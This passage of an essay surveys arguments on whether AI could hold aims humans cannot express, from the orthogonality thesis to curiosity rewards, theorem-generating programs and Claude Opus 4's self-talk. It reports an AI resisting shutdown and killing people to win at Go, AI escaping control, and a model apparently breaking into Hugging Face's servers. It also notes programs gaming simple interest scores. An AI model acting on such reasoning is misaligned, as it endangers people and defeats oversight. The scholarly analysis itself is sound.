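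But a network's calculations can't use the properties that are too long to describe. Suppose a network's adjustable numbers fill a one-gigabyte file. Any distinction the network draws, such as the one between states that lead it to print "yes" and states that lead it to print "no", can then be described in roughly one gigabyte, by giving the file and an instruction to run it.

Someone could run a gigabyte file of numbers to sort states into those that lead to "yes" and those that don't, without having a concept of the difference. She would be consulting a copy of the system, just as she might sort heaps by asking a pebble-sorter. A network could therefore use a distinction that no human understands, though the counting argument gives no reason to think that any network does. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most of the properties they count are arbitrary divisions or noise. A property matters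 only if it tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in what the model computes. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models use any such property for which humans have no concept, and they propose experiments to find out.

Their examples from artificial senses are more persuasive than the mathematics. An electronic nose responds to a chemical with a pattern across many gas sensors, and a network trained on such patterns may learn useful distinctions that match no smell people have a name for. Their linguistic example, that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, is weaker because English can express the difference in two words. They also expect a language model's representations to overlap heavily with human concepts, because people wrote most of what it learnt from.

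### What a larger mind could tell us

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram takes a position between the view that humans could understand everything a larger mind thinks and the view that they could understand none of it. He thinks the only general way to find out what many systems will do is to run them step by step, but that there are always pockets of regularity that allow shortcuts. Brains rely on these pockets, and concepts package them. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, whereas today's neural networks can contain millions of clusters of activity that look like concepts, most of which have no word. Wolfram leaves open whether these clusters would be useful as ideas outside the network that formed them.

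A larger brain could presumably hold more concepts and build more levels of abstraction. Wolfram guesses that it could explain its thoughts to us roughly, as one would to a five-year-old, but that we might be "basically blind" to many abstractions. He compares us to a dog that listens to people discussing philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

A five-year-old who hears that the Sun is a big ball of hot gas has learnt something true, but a dog that hears "fetch" in a discussion of Kant has learnt nothing about Kant. If an AI told us that its aim was "something like harmony", we might be in either position, and in both we would feel that we had understood a little. One difference is that the child's version can support some correct predictions, and a rough statement of an aim might do the same.

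Wolfram's own experience suggests that people could learn to understand some of what they now cannot. He has spent decades designing a programming language with highly abstract operations, including one that repeats any other operation a chosen number of times. People take months or years to get used to particular cases before they can work at the next level of abstraction, and they normally advance only one level at a time. Yet most higher abstractions stop feeling different in kind once he has understood them. He suspects that reaching further takes a mixture of education and brain capacity. If he is right, study might make some of an AI's aims expressible but leave others out of reach.

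He also asks where a larger mind would "want to go". He sees infinitely many directions in which to build abstractions, and thinks that humans took theirs largely through accidents of history. A mind that took another direction might set itself goals very different from any that people have had. This is speculation, and he often writes "presumably", but it suggests how an AI could have an inexpressible aim. The AI would need to value something that depends on a long series of ideas, each built on the last, that humans had never begun to develop and could not work through.

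Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, is more sceptical about minds that nobody can make sense of. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he holds that words for consciousness have meaning only through what is public, which includes behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. If an entity behaved in complex ways that remained completely unintelligible despite the best efforts of scientists and scholars, he argues, the language of consciousness would not apply to it. There would then be no hidden fact about whether it had strange experiences forever closed to us. He calls the region of possible minds where such entities would fall the "void of inscrutability".

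One could similarly argue that a completely inscrutable system has no aims, but Shanahan doesn't, and his emphasis on mechanism counts against that conclusion in some cases. If researchers found that a xeno-representation was steering a system, they would have public evidence of an aim that they could not state.

Shanahan's example of a white cube from the Moon also suggests that an aim can exist before anyone can recognise it. The cube is featureless and does nothing that looks purposeful, but scientists discover that its heat patterns amount to a computation. After much study, they work out that the computation simulates a world containing an agent. Engineers then insert an object into that world through which people can interact with the agent. If the agent was already avoiding some things and seeking others, it would be odd to say that it acquired its aims when the engineers arrived.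 Shanahan can accept this, since he requires only that such an encounter be possible in principle. But then a system counts as inscrutable only if no method of investigation could ever make it understandable, and no number of failed attempts to understand a real AI would prove that.

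## Whether intelligence limits what an AI can want

A mind might be unlikely to have an aim that no human can express, even if it could have one. Some philosophers think that intelligence restricts what a mind will want, because a clever enough mind would see that some pursuits are worthwhile and others are not. If they are right, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would not devote itself to sorting pebbles, and its mathematics and art might be recognisable continuations of ours.

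### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom denies that intelligence restricts aims in this way. According to his orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi could be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator or far more intelligent than any mathematician. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The AI could use this skill to invent faster algorithms for calculating the digits, but wanting the digits would not itself be an error of planning.

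The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that an extremely intelligent AI could still want to calculate pi, even if believing that something is worth doing can by itself motivate an agent. The AI might want the digits strongly enough to override a belief that calculating them is a waste of time. It might also never form that belief, or have nothing like beliefs at all. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, an AI's beliefs about what is worth doing wouldn't by themselves limit what it wants, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom similarly argues that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an AI could plan impeccably and lack whatever faculty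 such understanding requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more direct argument in *Orthogonality*. They describe someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She may find the cubes boring, but she will still work out how to make them efficiently and keep making them. They then describe a second mind, with no family and no payment, in which the same calculations control action directly. It would be just as good at making cubes, and it would make them for their own sake.

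This argument extends to aims that humans can't express. If an AI could reliably make "florn" patterns in return for computing time, another AI could make them because it wanted them. The argument doesn't show that any mind could represent florn, which is what Davidson and Nagel disagreed about. It also assumes that planning can work independently of the values it serves, which some critics deny.

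Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complains of a "switcheroo" that replaces the modest claim about possibility with a claim about likelihood, making hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the two claims separate. They say that the thesis has no bearing on how easy any particular aim is to create, and they rely on a separate argument that training tends to produce complex and unintended preferences. Anyone who expects AI to have strange aims also needs an argument about what is likely.

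### Truth, beauty and goodness

*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, contrasts Hume's view with one it attributes to Immanuel Kant. Humeans think that learning more about the world may tell you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. Kantians think that it should, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. One reader objected that this misrepresents Hume, since someone who wants to drink what is in a glass because they think it is gin will stop wanting to when they learn it is petrol. But that person wanted to drink from the glass only as a way of getting gin, which they still want. The reader also doubted that Kant's basic principle, which is purely formal, directs anyone towards a particular end.

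The essay's argument for convergence starts from the premise that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why anything exists, and the discovery might transform the desires of any rational agent. The essay argues that we can't be confident this won't happen until we understand the universe ourselves. This uncertainty is a fair reason for caution, but it gives little reason to expect convergence. The essay also grants that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without being rational in the sense the argument requires.

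Even if superintelligences did converge, they might converge on something alien to us. According to the essay, they could come to believe in a God to whom humans are irrelevant. They could also agree on a purpose that humans can't understand, just as adults agree about calculus, which Nagel's nine-year-olds will never follow.

Zsolt Tanko (2026), in *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any superintelligence that acts in the world and maintains itself will value the true, the beautiful and the good, as humans already do. It needs truth because it can't act effectively on a false picture of its surroundings. It needs a sense of beauty because beautiful ideas tend to be simple and to apply widely, which makes beauty a useful guide in any subject. To keep itself going, it must sort circumstances into good and bad for itself, and this concern would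 come to shape all its thinking. Tanko admits that none of this is deductive and does not claim that such an AI would treat humans well.

On this view, we might be unable to follow an AI's theorems, but it would value its mathematics and art for reasons we share. One commenter asked why these goods would be anything more than instrumental, and suggested that an AI might find more beauty in spirals than in humans. Tanko replied that the argument could be restated in terms of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final aims share instrumental ones. This reply concedes a lot, because an AI that valued beauty only as a guide to good theories would drop it if it found a better guide. The argument about goodness has a similar gap, since an AI that wanted only digits of pi would also sort circumstances into good and bad for itself.

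### Aims that an AI has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) starts from the difficulty of stating a goal precisely. If programmers tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, they leave open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the AI has turned all the paper into more clips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

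It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final aim. If an AI changes its aim for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real aim all along. If it changes for no reason, it hasn't learnt anything. Petersen answers that an agent can fill in a vague aim by making its beliefs and desires cohere. Coherence rules out some aims, such as one that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, but it is too formal to be an aim itself. He thinks people reason this way too. When Scrooge comes to value cheer over money, he seems to have found a better aim, not just a different one.

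Petersen then extends the idea of coherence to an agent's goals over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and Bostrom allows that such a man might be irrational but still highly intelligent. In Sharon Street's version of the case, which Petersen borrows, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen infers that a coherent agent must treat the goals of its future selves as its own. For an AI that can copy itself, there would be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He thinks the same holds for predecessors, so the AI would try to make its goals cohere with those of its human designers and eventually with everyone's,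 which would amount to ethical reasoning.

The backward step is doubtful. A woman can know exactly what her parents hoped she would become and still become something else without being incoherent. Petersen himself gives only about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

Petersen also concedes that his argument may fail for goals simple enough to program directly, though he is inclined to think that no superintelligence could have such a goal. This exception matters a great deal for mathematical aims, because "calculate more digits of pi" leaves few questions open, such as whether a digit still counts after the machine erases it. "Find beautiful theorems" and "compose moving music" need at least as much interpretation as the paperclip goal, and an AI that consulted its designers' intentions would probably interpret them by human standards. If Petersen's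 argument is right, an AI's complicated artistic aims are likely to resemble ours, but it could still have a simple aim such as calculating pi.

### Curiosity without enjoyment

An AI might not value even truth for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an effective agent has to investigate the world, but they deny that it has to enjoy doing so. It can instead estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Suppose an odd patch of ground has a one in a hundred chance of hiding $1,000, and digging takes $5 worth of effort. Digging brings in $10 on average, so it is worth doing even for an agent that finds the patch uninteresting.

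Discoveries often prove useful in ways that nobody could have predicted, which seems to favour curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from past cases which kinds of apparently useless investigation tend to prove useful, and set aside time for them as a policy. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. Such a policy could outperform human curiosity, since people were long satisfied with an angry thunder god as the explanation of lightning, and many students are bored by the equations that now explain it.

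The agent would also have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. People open car doors to get into cars, and it would be odd to want a drug that made opening them delightful. Yudkowsky and Soares treat novelty the same way, imagining an AI that wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe for a million years, then make the best one over and over with everything that remained. An AI with a fixed taste in music could likewise try every style before settling on one piece forever. Human listeners might find the search fascinating but see no point in the repetition that followed.

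Yudkowsky and Soares consider passionless calculation the most likely outcome, but not certain. Developers can reward a program for exploring, and a language model might come to value a strategy for its own sake after that strategy proved useful in training, as humans came to value curiosity.

### Elegance in proofs

Mathematicians use their sense of beauty to choose which ideas to pursue, so elegance is a harder test of this reply. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one can do 99 additions, or notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs that each come to 101, for a total of 5,050. Pairing is quicker, and it gives a formula, n(n + 1)/2, for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to any n. An AI that took no pleasure in the idea would still prefer it, because it saves work now and helps with later problems.

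An AI that loved elegance would still pursue it when it brought no further practical benefit. Mathematicians sometimes look for a new proof of a theorem that nobody doubts because the known proof is ugly. An AI that cared only about usefulness would join them only if it expected to learn something it could apply elsewhere. That would be hard to estimate, since nobody has a formula for which ideas will matter in problems that haven't been posed yet. The AI would probably have to rely on judgement formed from many past successes, which would look very much like taste. This taste would remain instrumental as long as the AI revised it whenever it stopped leading to useful results.

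Training might turn a taste for elegance into a final aim. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine an AI that learned to prefer code that uses memory elegantly because the preference was useful, and kept it after it stopped being useful. A preference for short proofs could persist in the same way. So their argument shows that an AI could do mathematics brilliantly without loving elegance, but it is little help in predicting whether an AI trained on mathematics would love it.

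Even if human and AI mathematicians all had a use for elegance, their standards might differ. People can keep only a few things in mind, so they prize proofs that rest on a single idea. An AI that could survey a million cases at once might not think it clumsy for a proof to check them all. Tanko says a beautiful idea is "easier to understand", but that depends on who has to understand it. The case for convergence is weaker still in art. According to one argument that Yudkowsky and Soares report, musical taste helps people coordinate and remember things, but AI systems that can exchange files have no obvious need for music to do either.

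### Whether a clever mind would reconsider its aim

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise an argument that relies on Bostrom's thesis. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that AI threatens the survival of humanity. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, while the second concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goals one has. If so, the premises are about different kinds of intelligence and the conclusion doesn't follow.

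The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. The AI might work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can work this out would not also reflect on its goal.

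Häggström agrees that the AI could reflect on its goal but doubts that it would change that goal. To compare two goals it needs a criterion, and its only criterion is its present goal. If an AI that wants paperclips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. It would switch only in unusual circumstances, for example if a more powerful AI promised it 10^17 paperclips for doing so. Häggström can't think of any kind of reasoning that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. The Go-playing AI could consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. If "bad" means leading to fewer wins, the claim is false. If it means violating the Ten Commandments, the claim may be true, but the AI has no reason to care.

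Häggström also says that this reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them made the agent act on them. He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". But he admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final aim like making paperclips is possible, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption. A similar argument that an AI would share human mathematical taste would need truths about beauty that move everyone who learns them. Agreement about proofs would not be enough, since an AI could accept every theorem humans have proved and have no interest in proving another.

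Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong. An AI that keeps revising its aims might end up with one of a limited number of possible sets of aims, depending on which aims it started with. On Bostrom's thesis it could end up with almost any aims, while on the Tall Order every such AI would end up with the same ones. If the middle position is right, an AI that began with human interests might keep something like them, while another that began elsewhere might end up with aims we would find bizarre.

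### Aims learnt from human writing

Häggström's reply works best for an AI with one clear aim. He remarks that humans are often unsure of their final goals, and that it is debatable whether they have any. Language models may be more like humans in this respect. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models at all.

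According to Heylighen, evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for choosing actions, such as the dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These mechanisms often conflict, and no single score combines them. For example, a hungry person might overeat and remember her diet only an hour later. Heylighen thinks a language model has no inherent values because it has no body to maintain, but it acquires human preferences along with human knowledge. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly not choose "OK", because the people whose writing it learnt from would not have written that.

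Heylighen adds that any intelligent system needs some built-in preferences. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, different ways, too many for any computer to examine. An agent therefore needs to know what is relevant before it starts to calculate, and in his view values supply this knowledge. An AI that judged every possible step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish deliberating.

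But chess doesn't fit Heylighen's argument well. Chess engines can't examine every game either, yet they beat all human players by estimating which positions are promising, and those estimates serve no aim except winning. Intelligence does seem to require a way of ignoring most options, but a filter built for one narrow aim can provide it. Heylighen could fairly reply that the world is far more open-ended than chess, and nobody has shown that a system with a single aim could handle it.

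His account of how models choose intermediate steps also fits badly with the attack on Hugging Face. He expects a model to choose steps that are plausible by the standards of common sense and ethics, which would hardly include breaking into another company's servers. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, since it can reward behaviour that succeeds even if it resembles nothing in human writing.

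These objections don't refute Heylighen's doubt that such systems have a single fixed aim. A model that learnt from millions of writers probably has many preferences that vary with context, and it would be surprising if it cared only about pi. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds, not the ones people now train. Bostrom himself thought that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, although the copying could corrupt them. Language models may inherit human motives more loosely, by learning from human writing. If so, any interest they take in mathematics or art should start out close to ours.

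Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that could reproduce without human help. Selection would favour the variants that spread best, and these might evolve values that conflict with human ones. They might compete with people for electricity, for example, which would be dangerous but easy to understand.

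## Programs built to find mathematics or art interesting

If a language model picks up its interests from human writing, they should start out close to ours. But engineers can also give a program an interest directly, by rewarding it for what it finds out. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since 1990 on a reward of this kind that doesn't refer to human taste. He proposes that something is interesting to a learner for as long as the learner is getting better at compressing it.

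### A reward for compression

To compress a record is to find a shorter description from which one can rebuild it. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, and someone who knows it can describe a thousand observations of falling apples far more briefly than by listing every position. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a program that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to improve its method of compression. Each improvement earns a reward:

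reward = C(old method, record) − C(new method, record)

Here C is the number of bits a method needs to reproduce the record. If the old method needed 1,000,000 bits and the new one needs 900,000, the reward is 100,000. Another part of the program learns which actions tend to lead to such rewards, which steers the program towards things it can learn to compress.

The old and new compression methods have to be compared on the same record. Otherwise a program could earn a reward without learning anything, by turning from a busy street to a blank wall, which takes fewer bits to describe. Schmidhuber's earliest version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which could keep a program in front of a screen of random dots forever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement instead. The program then gets no reward for watching the dots, because no method can compress them. It soon gets none for watching a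 dark room either, because it can already describe the room in a few bits.

In Schmidhuber's theory, a thing is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. He applies this to mathematics, art and humour because he thinks all three offer patterns that the observer has not yet learnt. A mathematician who discovers a general law no longer has to remember each case separately. A song that someone has just heard ten times is too predictable to be interesting, and one in a completely unfamiliar style may seem arbitrary, but one in between lets the listener pick up something new. A joke makes the hearer suddenly notice what two familiar ideas share, so the hearer can describe them more briefly together than separately. He thinks the main difference is that a scientist writes the new pattern down, whereas someone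 looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

His evidence that the theory applies to people is mostly anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test this. He also sets aside pleasures with other sources, such as loving a song because it recalls a first kiss, so the theory explains at most part of why people like art.

Schmidhuber's formula also treats all compression alike. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose laws compress the record of where the planets have been, with a stenographer who compresses the same record by writing it in shorthand. Only Kepler helps us understand the planets, but the formula would reward both. One could reply that shorthand saves space only once, whereas Kepler's laws also predict where the planets will be next year. That seems right, but it suggests that we value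 the prediction, and that compression is only a sign of it.

### When a pattern looks like noise

Suppose a program 200 bits long turns a 20-bit seed into a string of 1,000 bits that looks random. A weak learner that can't find the program has to store all 1,000 bits, so it earns no reward and has no basis for distinguishing the string from noise. A strong learner that finds the program can store the program and the seed instead, which takes 220 bits and earns a reward of 780. If the source then produces another string from a new seed, the strong learner can try all 2^20 seeds, about a million, and store the one that reproduces the string. Storing the new seed takes only 20 more bits, but the learner earns no further reward because its method hasn't improved.

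So for a while the strong learner has a reason to study a source that the weak learner ignores. The same formula rewards both, so they share a standard but differ in ability. If someone ran the program for them, they would also agree that it prints the string.

Whether the difference in taste lasts depends on how easily the strong learner can pass on what it found. A program of 200 bits takes up as much space as 25 letters of text, so the strong learner could tell it to the weak learner, which could then run it and save the same 780 bits. Similarly, Schmidhuber observed that people tended to like his drawing of a butterfly and a vase more if they understood how he had constructed it from a pattern of circles. But if the strong learner's program filled a gigabyte, a person could run it without understanding it and might find its output as dull as before.

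The digits of pi follow a pattern but look like noise. Schmidhuber points out that a simple statistical learner can't predict the next digit better than by guessing, although a very short program computes them all. Once a learner has that program, more digits bring it no further reward under his scheme, which rewards learning new patterns, so the scheme would not produce Bostrom's AI that calculates pi forever. The learner would also lose interest in sorting pebbles once it had worked out the rule about primes. Its general aim would be easy to state, but it would keep moving on to patterns it hadn't yet learnt, and people might soon lose track of them. These patterns might not matter to anyone, because the learner could also get its reward from an endless series of puzzles that it set for itself.

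*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also treats interest as relative to an observer. The paper calls a system *open-ended* if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later item T, some item T′ after T is harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if studying more items always reduces the error on a given later one, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T. A screen of random dots eventually stops being novel, since an observer who knows that the dots are random has nothing more to learn. A screen that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels stops being learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer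 predict the next.

Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them, but a student of engineering could keep learning. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student. The 1,000-bit strings are open-ended for neither learner, because the weak one can't learn the pattern and the strong one soon knows all of it. To keep the strong learner interested, the source would have to keep changing its program in ways that built on earlier versions.

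Hughes and colleagues also give the real case of AlphaZero, which learnt Go by playing against itself and at some point in its training became too unusual for an average human player to learn from. They infer that superhuman AI will interest humans only as far as we can learn to understand it, and that an AI with a better memory than ours may still find its own work open-ended when we no longer do. However, AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, so the case shows that a program can produce work its observers can't follow, but not that the program had tastes they lacked.

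### AM, EURISKO and HR

Programs that choose their own mathematics are older than Schmidhuber's theory. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described the Automated Mathematician (AM), which explored elementary set theory and number theory. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, explains that AM rated each concept using heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. A rating could depend on how many examples a concept had, or on its links to other highly rated concepts. AM used these ratings to decide what to explore next, and it rediscovered the prime numbers. Lenat's later program EURISKO could also rate and modify the heuristics. For example, if a heuristic had often led to interesting concepts, EURISKO could make a more specialised version of it.

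Critics often attribute the success of both programs to Lenat's own choices. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that AM had 243 heuristics. Lenat wrote them already knowing elementary number theory, so he could easily have favoured rules that led to primes, even without meaning to. EURISKO could change its rules, but it still needed a standard for judging which changes were good. AM's discovery has some value, because applying a rule of thumb is different from looking up a definition, but it is poor evidence of what a program would find interesting without human guidance.

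Simon Colton's program HR, which he developed with colleagues around 2000, used a few general rules to make new concepts from old ones. Rules like these can lead from multiplication to the primes in three steps. The first step is to define x as dividing y when x times some whole number equals y. The second is to count the numbers that divide y, and the third is to pick out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. HR scored its concepts and conjectures on qualities such as novelty, applicability and comprehensibility.

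Tsoukalas and colleagues define two of the scores exactly. Applicability is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps it took to build the concept, so primes built in three steps would score one third. The comprehensibility score keeps a program near concepts that people can understand, but only because its designer chose to reward them. Without such a score, a program that built concepts in thousands of steps would earn no reward for choosing simpler ones.

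### A program that sets its own problems

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system with less human guidance than HR. Minimo is a language model that starts with random weights instead of training on human text. People give it only the axioms of a subject, and it learns to pose conjectures and prove them, whereas AM judged its conjectures by evidence and didn't try to prove them. In Minimo, a conjecture counts as interesting if it is hard for the current model but still provable. As the model improves, old conjectures become too easy and it has to find harder ones.

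In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures and searched for proofs. The training procedure labelled a proved statement "hard" if its proof was among the 10 percent to which the current model assigned the lowest probability, and trained the model to produce more statements with that label. At first Minimo could prove only about 10 to 20 percent of its conjectures, so Poesia and colleagues also trained it on statements it had proved by accident. For example, a search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may arrive at 2 + 1 = 3 on the way. Without these extra examples, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

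The researchers tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and the theory of groups, which are collections of things that can be combined and inverted, such as the rotations of a square. In group theory the average proof grew from 2.67 steps in the first round to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a teaching game about whole numbers, none of which it had trained on.

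Minimo's conjectures were less impressive. The group-theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the element that changes nothing when combined with another, like the number 1 in multiplication, so both sides equal e and the brackets only add length. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo could not save its results as lemmas or invent definitions, so it usually made conjectures harder by making them longer.

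Human mathematicians would see no point in a theorem like this. Minimo chose it because it had an easily understood reward and lacked the means to find anything better, not because of a pattern too deep for people to see. Schmidhuber's strong learner, by contrast, has strange tastes because of what it can do. So if an AI takes up mathematics that looks pointless to us, that alone is not a sign that it understands more than we do.

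Other programs share Minimo's problem. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that programs which write theorems to train a prover tend to make them artificially complex. They propose rewarding a more diverse set of theorems instead, which is again a human judgement about what the program should do.

*Compression is all you need* (2026) helps explain why definitions matter. In Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in the proof language Lean, the written length of a statement stays about the same however many layers of definitions lie beneath it, but replacing every defined term with its definition makes the length grow exponentially with the number of layers. If each definition used the previous one twice, for instance, thirty layers would turn one symbol into about a billion, and a program without definitions would have to write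 them all out. The paper proposes using this kind of compression to guide AI agents towards short statements with enormous proofs. That would steer them away from theorems like Minimo's, but also towards the kind of mathematics that, as the paper notes, suits human minds.

### Learning what people find interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues let a program search for its own measure of how interesting a concept is. They built an environment called FERMAT, whose rules for making definitions and conjectures resemble HR's. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote short programs to score new concepts. The researchers tested how well each program guided exploration, and the model then revised the best ones. The team compared an existing method of this kind, FunSearch, with their own version, EvoAbstract, which also saves useful pieces of code for later programs.

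The researchers judged a scoring program by how many items from a human-chosen list it led to. The list had 180 items for number theory and 67 for a number system with only 27 elements. The table gives the average number of items each method found in a 60-second run.

| Method of choosing | Number theory, from zero and "add one" | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | System of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
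| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's comprehensibility score | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Single attempts by GPT-4o, averaged | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Starting from basic arithmetic, the program found about five times as many items when guided by the evolved scores as when it chose at random. The same rules for making concepts led to very different mathematics depending on the measure of interest, which lends some support to the criticism of AM. Starting from zero and "add one", the program reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. Starting from basic arithmetic, it reached the primes, but by then it had produced so many other concepts that it could do little with the primes. One of the best measures also scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

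The search selected its measures using the same lists that supplied the final scores, so the results don't show how well the measures would work elsewhere. The lists also limit what this experiment could discover about taste, because a program earned points only for things that humans had already found interesting. A program that developed a rich theory no human had thought of would have scored nothing for it, and the search would have discarded the measure that led to it.

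Later work often relies even more openly on human judgement. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) gives its agents a written scale that rates a conjecture 1 out of 3 for interest if few people would care about it. Gangloff instead tried to measure what mathematicians value by using the 3,205 theorems that Mathlib contributors had marked as main results. He combined features such as proof length and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath a theorem into a single score. When he compared a main result with an ordinary theorem from the same branch of mathematics, this score ranked the main result higher 78.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some recent systems use alone, did so 68.5 percent of the time.

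A program that maximises one simple measure is likely to drift away from human interests. Those interests are also surprisingly uniform. People single out theorems by marking them as main results, putting them on lists or naming them, and all three kinds of choice mostly favour the same features. Separate scores for each branch of mathematics did no better than a common score, although individual authors had small, stable preferences of their own. However, all of these judges were human, and Gangloff cautions that people in one culture may agree because they have learnt to value the same things. We can't tell from his results whether a different kind of mind would agree with them.

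His score was much worse at distinguishing a real theorem from close variants written by a language model. Once he removed clues from the surrounding text, the score ranked the real theorem first in 33 percent of groups, compared with 21 percent for random choice. This small advantage disappeared for kinds of variant that he had left out when fitting the score. An AI that pursued such a score could therefore produce a great deal of mathematics that looked right on every feature the score measured but that no mathematician would have chosen.

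These experiments used small domains and, by the standards of late 2026, weak models, so they give little evidence of what the strongest systems would do with the same rewards. Gangloff notes that Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own. But people set that goal, as they did for the other major results he mentions.

Schmidhuber's formula gives a plausible route from greater ability to interests that humans don't share. A system that could find patterns we can't would be rewarded for studying things that look like noise to us, and would soon get no reward from much of what we enjoy. None of the mathematical programs here tested this, because none could find deep patterns that its makers could not. A proper test would need a learner much more capable than its observers, and a reward that didn't depend on a list of human favourites. The observers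 might not understand what the learner had found, but they could run its old and new compression methods on the same data and count the bits saved.

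## What language models do when they are free to choose

A language model has no built-in reward for interesting patterns like the one Schmidhuber gave his learners. The most direct way to find out what it would pursue is to give it no task and watch. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4 by connecting two copies of the model and letting them talk with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". It described the result in the model's system card (May 2025), its report on tests of the model.

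In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in an increasingly poetic and spiritual style, often with Buddhist themes. By the thirtieth turn, they were commonly exchanging Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. In a set of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to end in, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The copies also often discussed communication between AIs or made up stories together, but Anthropic does not list mathematics among the common themes.

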